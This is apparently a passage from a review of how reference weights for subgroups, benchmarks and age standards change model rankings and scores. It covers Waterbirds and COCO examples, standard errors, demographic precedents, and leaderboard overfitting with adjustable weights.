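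Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. In Linzmayer and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, τ between the ordinary and equally weighted rankings is 0.818. With no ties, this means 6 of the 66 pairs of models switched order. No model moved more than three places, and the first and last kept their positions.

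About a quarter of the total weight moves in this comparison, almost the same as between matched-marginal and equal-within-label weights on Waterbirds. But the four levels are labels, so weighting them equally is more like changing π than changing λ. Small differences between models also reverse easily, and the models in third to sixth place were within two points of each other, while the leader was six points ahead of the next model.

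Changing the source of the cases had a larger effect than equalising the levels. Without the cases from Reddit, which make up about a third of the total, τ fell to 0.758 and GPT-5-mini dropped from third place to eighth. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the ranking is broadly stable but that absolute scores and some positions in the middle depend on the mixture of cases.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) weights whole benchmarks instead of subgroups. It draws 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and checks whether the model that leads under equal weights still leads. The average weight is always one sixth, but the weights can be spread more or less widely around it.

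| Standard deviation of each weight (percentage points) | Draws in which the leader changes (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 |
| 14 | 38 |
| 29 | 63 |

The standard deviations come from the formula for the Dirichlet distribution, a common way to draw random shares that sum to one. In the middle row, where all sets of weights are equally likely, 23 different models ranked first under at least one set of weights. A figure such as "the leader changes in 38% of cases" therefore means little without the range of weights used to produce it.

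Changes at the top are also a very sensitive measure with 4,576 models, since many can be close to the leader. When Sha and Zhao removed one benchmark whose results closely matched another's, the leader fell to fourth place, although τ was still 0.946 and nine of the top ten models stayed there. By contrast, when an evaluator compares a baseline with one new method, only one pair can reverse.

*Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* studies rare groups hidden inside a class, such as uncommon types of a disease. It merges the classes of existing datasets into a larger and a smaller class, and treats the original classes inside the smaller one as "subconcepts". In one constructed example, recall is 95% on a subconcept that makes up 90% of the smaller class, and 10% on another that makes up the remaining 10%. Weighting the subconcepts by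 their observed shares gives a recall of 86.5% for the whole class, while weighting them equally gives 52.5%.

The experiments measure whether datasets with a high overall score also have a high score on their largest or smallest subconcept. Across 48 tabular datasets, overall balanced accuracy (average recall over classes) had a correlation of 0.985 with the score on the largest subconcept and 0.789 with the score on the smallest. Weighting the subconcepts of the smaller class equally narrowed the gap between these correlations from 0.196 to 0.047. The gap was 0.129 when the evaluator had to predict which subconcept each test example belonged to.

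The pattern was similar in a separate collection of eight datasets, although correlations from so few datasets are very uncertain. In some of the medical and text data, equal weighting raised the score because the rare subconcepts were easier. These results confirm that an average depends mainly on its largest groups. They do not show how models rank, because the correlations compare scores across datasets.

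### Sampling error under different weights

Models can also change places because of chance differences in the test images. If a subgroup has n test images and the model's true accuracy on it is a, the variance of the measured accuracy is a(1−a)/n. A weighted score adds up these variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance of the score = Σ w²·a(1−a)/n.

The square root is the standard error. A small subgroup with a large weight contributes most of it, because its weight is squared and its n is small.

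A random sample of 10,000 images with the fork and table rates from COCO would contain about 228 images with both objects, 72 with only a fork, 772 with only a table and 8,928 with neither. The following standard errors assume 50% accuracy on every subgroup. That is unrealistically low for images without a fork, but using the same accuracy for every subgroup isolates the effect of the weights.

| Reference weights | Standard error of recall (points) | Standard error of overall accuracy (points) |
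|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Equal-within-label | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Matched-marginal | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Uniform subgroup | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Recall is least precise under matching, which puts 90% of the weight for recall on the 72 forks without tables. An evaluator would need about 3.4 times as many images to measure recall as precisely as under the original weights. Overall accuracy, however, is almost as precise under matching as under the original weights. Equal-within-label weights nearly double its standard error because almost half of the score depends on the 772 tables without forks. Uniform weights are the least precise for overall accuracy because they also give a quarter of the total weight to the 72 forks without tables.

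With 30 images per subgroup, the minimum in Plumb and colleagues' evaluation, and an accuracy of 50%, recall has a standard error of 6.5 points under equal-within-label weights and 8.3 under matching at the fork rates. A standard error of 2 points would require about 310 images per subgroup under equal-within-label weights and about 510 under matching. The extra pictures from Google Images reduce the standard error, but they may differ from COCO photographs in ways that affect accuracy.

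A comparison of two models can be more precise than either score, because both models usually see the same test images. An image that both classify correctly, or that both get wrong, does not affect the difference between them. Suppose that in one subgroup only the first model is right on a share b of the images, and only the second is right on a share c. The variance of the difference in accuracy is then

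[b + c − (b − c)²] / n.

For example, if the first model is right on 60% of the 72 forks without tables and the second on 50%, with b at 15% and c at 5%, the standard error of the difference is 5.1 points. It would be 8.2 points if the two results were treated as independent. To compare balanced scores, the evaluator calculates the variance of the difference for each subgroup, multiplies it by the squared weight and adds up the results. This requires both models' answers on each image, which a table of subgroup accuracies does not contain.

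Linzmayer and colleagues use a paired comparison to test whether models judge urgency better when they choose one of four levels or when they answer in free text. They apply McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that a model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% in both formats, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is ±3.6 points. Without pairing, it would be about ±5.1 points. The same method works for comparing two models tested on the same cases.

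In the Waterbirds comparison, the model with true groups leads the model with detected groups by 1.9 points under matched-marginal weights, with a standard error of about 0.5 points even without pairing. With the original weights, the model with detected groups leads by only 0.7 points, again with a standard error of about 0.5, so that part of the original ranking is uncertain. Ordinary training leads the model with true groups by 1.7 points, which is about four standard errors.

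Variation between training runs is a separate source of error, and more test images do not reduce it. Kumar's results come from single runs, so they can't be used to estimate it. The standard deviations that Plumb and colleagues report measure this variation, but not the error from a small test set. If all trials use the same 30 images in a subgroup, a difference can be stable across trials and still depend on which images the evaluators happened to collect.

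## Arguments for and against each choice of weights

Experiments can show that models rank differently under two balanced distributions, but which ranking to use depends on what the evaluator wants the score to measure.

### Equal weights when the future is unknown

Plumb and colleagues argue for equal-within-label weights on the grounds that an evaluator who does not know how often Spurious will accompany Main in use should not cause an importance flip. For forks, the argument is stronger than they make it. Dining tables accompany most forks but few of the other images, so only λ = 0.5 avoids reversing the order of either pair of subgroups. A lower λ reverses the order of the two subgroups with forks, and a higher λ reverses the order of the two without.

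The argument is weaker for most other pairs. Sheep, for example, are rare in COCO with or without a dog in the picture, so every λ below 0.5 keeps the original order for both labels. In eight of the nine pairs for which Plumb and colleagues give rates, matching causes no flips, so avoiding flips is no reason to prefer 0.5 for those pairs.

Equal weights can also give much more weight to rare subgroups among images without Main. When Main is a bird and Spurious is a sheep, equal weights raise the weight of images with a sheep but no bird from about 1% to 48.5%. Each of these images then counts about 50 times as much as before, and almost half of the score depends on whether the detector mistakes sheep for birds.

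Another argument for matching is that the original order of the subgroups by size may not be worth preserving. In COCO, forks on tables outnumber other forks because of the same correlation that the evaluator wants to remove. If that correlation is an accident of how the photographs were collected, then so is the order of the two subgroups.

An evaluator who does not know which weight to use might still choose 0.5 because it is neutral. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a result in favour of equal weights for easy and hard test questions in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They assume that the evaluator knows one model's average lead over another across the difficulty scale, but not where on the scale the lead occurs. Weighting all difficulties equally is then the only choice that maximises the worst-case lead.

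The same reasoning applies to λ. Suppose detector A's leads over B on Both and Just Main average 5 points. With λ = 0.5, A's lead in recall is exactly 5 points. With any other λ, it could be less than 5 points, because A's lead might be smaller on the subgroup with more weight.

But the proof gives equal weights only because it assumes that the known average is equally weighted. If the evaluator instead knew A's average lead with a tenth of the weight on Both, the same proof would give λ = 0.1. Sun and colleagues present equal weights as a default for evaluators without prior information and do not claim that equal weights are always best.

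A better reason for λ = 0.5 is that it gives both sides of each gap the same weight, so a failure on either side is clearly visible. Plumb and colleagues use similar reasoning about training. Their edited images contain grey boxes, and they had to choose what share of the images with boxes should contain Main. If this share matched the overall rate of Main, the boxes would not help the model predict Main. A share of 0.5 would maximise the model's loss if it relied on them. Plumb and colleagues say it is not clear which share is correct, and choose 0.5 because it actively discourages reliance on the boxes.

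### Keeping the observed rates

The argument for matched-marginal weights is that the evaluator distrusts only the association between Main and Spurious. The separate rates of forks and tables may well hold elsewhere, so the evaluator has no reason to change them.

Plumb and colleagues object to the flip from 3:1 to 1:9. Matching can also give rare attributes almost no weight in the evaluation. Birds with sheep would have 3% × 1%, or 0.03%, of the weight, so a detector that missed every one of them would lose at most 0.03 points. That is reasonable if the score is meant to predict the total number of errors, but it makes the score nearly useless for testing whether sheep confuse the detector.

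The rates may also be harder to separate from the correlation than the argument assumes. Makar and colleagues explain that such a correlation often comes from an unobserved third variable, such as the environment in which the data were collected. A change in that variable would usually change the rates too.

An invented example reproduces the COCO figures for forks. Suppose a tenth of all photographs show meals, and 28% of these contain a fork and 80% a table. Of the remaining photographs, 0.2% contain a fork and 2% a table. Forks and tables are independent within each kind of photograph, so the correlation arises only from mixing the two kinds. Photographing only meals would give a balanced distribution with λ = 0.8, and photographing only other scenes would give one with λ = 0.02. Neither would give λ = 0.5 or the matched value of 0.1.

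### Equal regard for every subgroup

One argument for uniform subgroup weights is that they are fair, since no subgroup counts for less because it is small. The argument is most persuasive when the subgroups consist of people, as in medical diagnosis. But weighting groups equally means weighting individuals unequally when the groups differ in size. At the fork rates, uniform weights make one image of a fork without a table count as much as 124 images with neither object. If the images were patients, a patient in the largest group would count for less than a hundredth as much as a patient in the smallest. An evaluator concerned about the group that fares worst can report worst-group accuracy instead.

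Uniform weights also change the rate of Main, so each COCO image with a fork counts 32 times as much as one without. This would be appropriate if a missed fork were 32 times as serious as a false alarm, but the justification would then be the relative seriousness of the errors, which the evaluator should state openly.

The weights also depend on how the evaluator divides the data, so dividing the same images differently can change which detector leads. With four equally weighted subgroups, fork detector A leads B in recall by 65.0% to 62.5%. Suppose the evaluator splits the images without tables into indoor and outdoor scenes, and each detector is equally accurate on both. With six equally weighted subgroups, two thirds of the weight on forks goes to forks without tables, and B leads by 58.3% to 56.7%.

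Equal-within-label weights have the same weakness if the evaluator extends them by giving every value of the attribute the same weight. Matched-marginal weights keep the total share of images with tables at 10%, however finely the evaluator divides the other images.

Weighting by subgroup can fail when the subgroups leave out the attribute that the model uses. In a case described in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, a chest X-ray model performed better for one sex, and resampling the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. After they balanced the test data for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for both sexes. Equal weights for men and women would not by themselves have removed the correlation with drains and wires.

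### Weights from the deployment population

All three choices are substitutes for knowing where the model will be used. An evaluator who knows this can set the weights directly. Sun and colleagues recommend doing so when possible, using a target distribution that reflects the intended mix of applications.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe a general form of re-weighting for disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's performance separately for each group. They choose a variable to control for, give it a reference distribution, and average the model's performance over that distribution. For example, an evaluator comparing a diagnostic model's accuracy on men with its accuracy on all patients could re-weight all patients so that the disease is as common among them as among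 men. Pfohl and colleagues advise choosing the control variables from knowledge of how the data arose, and reporting the re-weighted results alongside the ordinary results for each group.

Suppose a canteen wants a fork detector for a robot that clears tables. It takes 1,000 photographs with the robot's camera and counts the images in each subgroup. The table combines these invented counts with the accuracies of detectors A and B on all four subgroups, including the two without forks, where the detectors differ slightly.

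| Subgroup | Canteen images | Weight (%) | Detector A (%) | Detector B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 140 | 14 | 90 | 75 |
| Just Main | 60 | 6 | 40 | 50 |
| Just Spurious | 320 | 32 | 97 | 98 |
| Neither | 480 | 48 | 99 | 98.5 |
| Score | | | 93.6 | 92.1 |

The canteen should choose A. With the other rates unchanged, A leads whenever tables appear in more than 42% of the fork images. The observed share is 70%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so sampling error is too small to change the result. The canteen could not have made this choice from the COCO rates, because at those rates the order depends on the choice of reference.

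These deployment weights are unbalanced because tables appear in 70% of the canteen's fork images and 40% of the others, so A gets credit for using tables as a clue. If forks and tables were uncorrelated but each appeared as often overall, A's lead would fall from 1.4 points to less than 0.2. If the canteen moved the robot to the washing-up area, where only 2% of images show a table, B would lead by 1.5 points.

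An evaluator who wants to know how a model will perform in one stable setting should therefore use that setting's weights, even if they give higher scores to models that rely on Spurious. Plumb and colleagues concede that removing such reliance may not be worthwhile when the distribution is certain not to shift. A balanced score is more useful when the setting may change or when a developer releases one model for many settings.

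Knowing the subgroup rates is also not always enough. Pfohl and colleagues show that when data selection depends on the outcome or on group membership, results for the selected data may not apply to the full population. New weights change how much each subgroup counts, but they cannot correct for unusual images within a subgroup. For example, the canteen's forks might be plastic, while those in the test set are metal.

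Like Makar and colleagues, Pfohl and colleagues warn that re-weighting can make estimates unstable. They describe an alternative by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, who compare two groups on a distribution concentrated where both have data. With p and q for the shares of a given value of the control variable in the two groups, its weight in the new distribution is proportional to

p·q / (p + q).

For forks, the two groups are the images with and without a fork, and the control variable is the presence of a table. Tables appear in 76% of the first group and 8% of the second, and the formula gives λ = 0.27. No image then gets more than 3.5 times its original weight, compared with 6.3 times under equal-within-label weights. If one group had only images with tables, the formula would give no weight to images without tables. The method makes the score more stable, but it chooses λ based on what the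 available data can measure well, and 0.27 describes neither COCO nor any planned use.

### Precedents in statistics

Demographers faced the same choice of weights long before machine learning. Older people die at higher rates, so a population with many old people can have a high overall death rate even if its death rate at each age is low. To compare populations, statisticians average the death rates of each population's age groups, weighting each group by its share of a fixed "standard population". A re-weighted score uses the same formula, with the four subgroups in place of age groups.

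From 1943, the United States age-adjusted its death rates using a standard based on its 1940 population. *Age Standardization of Death Rates* (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998) explains the decision to replace it with one based on the population of 2000. The change took effect with the data for 1999 (Hoyert and Anderson, 2001, *Age-adjusted Death Rates*) and raised the weight of people aged 65 and over from 6.8% to 12.6%.

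| US death rates | 1940 standard | 2000 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000, 1995 | 503.9 | 918.5 |
| Change, 1979 to 1995 | −12.6% | −9.2% |
| Ratio of black to white death rates | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The last row comes from the CDC, the US public health agency. It attributes the smaller ratio to the new standard's greater weight on older people, among whom the racial difference is smaller. The new standard made the gap look narrower even though no one's risk of dying had changed.

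Changing the weights can even reverse a trend. Between 1979 and 1995, cancer death rates fell among people under 65 and rose by 15% among older people. Using the three broad age groups for which Anderson and Rosenberg print rates, we calculate that cancer mortality fell by 3.5% with the 1940 weights and rose by 1.6% with the 2000 weights. This calculation is rough, since the published rate under the 1940 standard, which uses finer age groups, fell by 0.7%.

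Anderson and Rosenberg say that no correct standard population exists. The usual guidance is to choose a standard that is not abnormal compared with the populations under study, and to examine the rates for each age group as well. One reason for changing the standard was to get government agencies to use the same one, because at least three were in use. A 1997 workshop found no compelling technical reason to switch, but concluded that a uniform and more contemporary standard might serve public health better. Machine learning evaluators could likewise agree on one set of weights to make their results comparable, without claiming that it is the only correct one.

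Experimenters face a similar choice when they have more observations for some combinations of conditions than for others. By default, emmeans, a package for the statistical language R, averages the results with equal weights. The R Documentation's *emmeans* page describes several alternatives. "Outer" weights are the product of the separate rates of each factor, so they are the same as matched-marginal weights. The page compares them to the expected counts in a test of independence. "Cells" weights follow the observed frequencies, as the original distribution does.

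Equal weights make sense in a designed experiment because the experimenter decides how often each condition occurs. If a plant trial loses some pots, the number left under each fertiliser is no measure of which fertiliser matters more. In observational data, the frequencies may describe a real population, which is a reason to keep them. The choice between equal-within-label and matched-marginal weights similarly depends on whether the rate of Spurious in the data describes a population of interest or only how someone assembled the dataset. Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so its rate of water backgrounds doesn't describe any population of real photographs. In X-rays from a single hospital, the rate of a patient characteristic may describe the patients the model will serve.

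The package's guide to *messy data* makes an exception for factors on the causal path between the treatment and the outcome, and recommends weights based on their observed frequencies, usually with the "cells" option. If people put forks on tables to eat, a fork's presence is part of the reason a table is present, and an analyst could argue for keeping the observed 76%. This would give up independence, and the causal argument conflicts with Makar and colleagues' assumption that neither attribute causes the other.

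### Weights chosen after the results

There are reasonable arguments for each set of weights, so a researcher could compute all the scores and then defend the most favourable one. At COCO's rates, the developer of detector A could report the score under matched-marginal or uniform weights, while the developer of detector B could report the score under equal-within-label weights. Both could cite earlier papers and claim to have the better detector.

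Fixing the weights before testing prevents the results from influencing them, though it does not make the weights appropriate. The researcher should also fix the subgroup definitions and say whether the rates come from the training data, the test data or a planned use, since each of these can change the weights.

Publishing the accuracy and number of test images for every subgroup lets readers apply their own weights. It also shows them differences between subgroups that an average hides, which is why both Pfohl and colleagues and Anderson and Rosenberg want separate results reported alongside adjusted ones. If no single pair of rates is defensible, the researcher can justify a range for each rate and report one detector's lead over the other at the four combinations of endpoints. For detectors A and B, the summary would be that their order depends on the rates of forks and tables. That is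 less convenient than naming a winner, but more useful to readers who know those rates for their own application.

### When users choose the weights

A public leaderboard could let every user choose their own weights. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study how much test data such a leaderboard needs to keep all its reported scores close to what the models would achieve on the whole population. In their model, developers submit k models one after another, all tested on the same hidden examples. After each submission, a user chooses weights for the d criteria, and the leaderboard reports the best score so far under those weights. Developers and users can base each choice on the earlier answers.

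Allowing many possible weights increases the risk that developers overfit to the test examples through feedback on their submissions. A model may set a record partly because it happens to suit those particular examples, and models built on it inherit that accidental fit. If the weights are fixed, a submission reveals something about the hidden examples only when it sets a new overall record, and the number of records by a clear margin is limited. Many more submissions can set records when the weights can vary, because a model that is mediocre overall can still be the best under some weights, and each record reveals something about the hidden examples.

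Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the test set needed for k submissions grows in proportion to log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the necessary test set grows in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. These are worst-case results, and they hold even if users fix their whole sequence of weights before the first submission. The √k requirement also remains if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately best.

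Four subgroups give four criteria, so they belong to the milder case. If π is fixed, each score is a weighted average of the model's scores at λ = 0 and λ = 1, which leaves only two criteria. But the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten binary attributes and a binary label define 2,048 subgroups, whereas log k is only about 14 for a million submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks to see whether the problem can occur in practice. They submitted thousands of "routers", which send each question to one of two existing models at random, and used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the ones that scored best by chance into a final router. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. When it also showed the task-by-task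 scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the figure rose to 95.2%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development, without a deliberate attack, causes the same problem.

Detailed results therefore have a drawback when developers keep reusing the test set. Published subgroup accuracies let readers compute a score for any weights, so they reveal at least as much as a leaderboard with adjustable weights. Organisers can limit the damage by collecting new test images or by restricting the weights users may choose. Allouah and Duchi propose a mechanism that adds a model's results, with some random noise, only when they clearly improve on the best score under at least one permitted set of weights.
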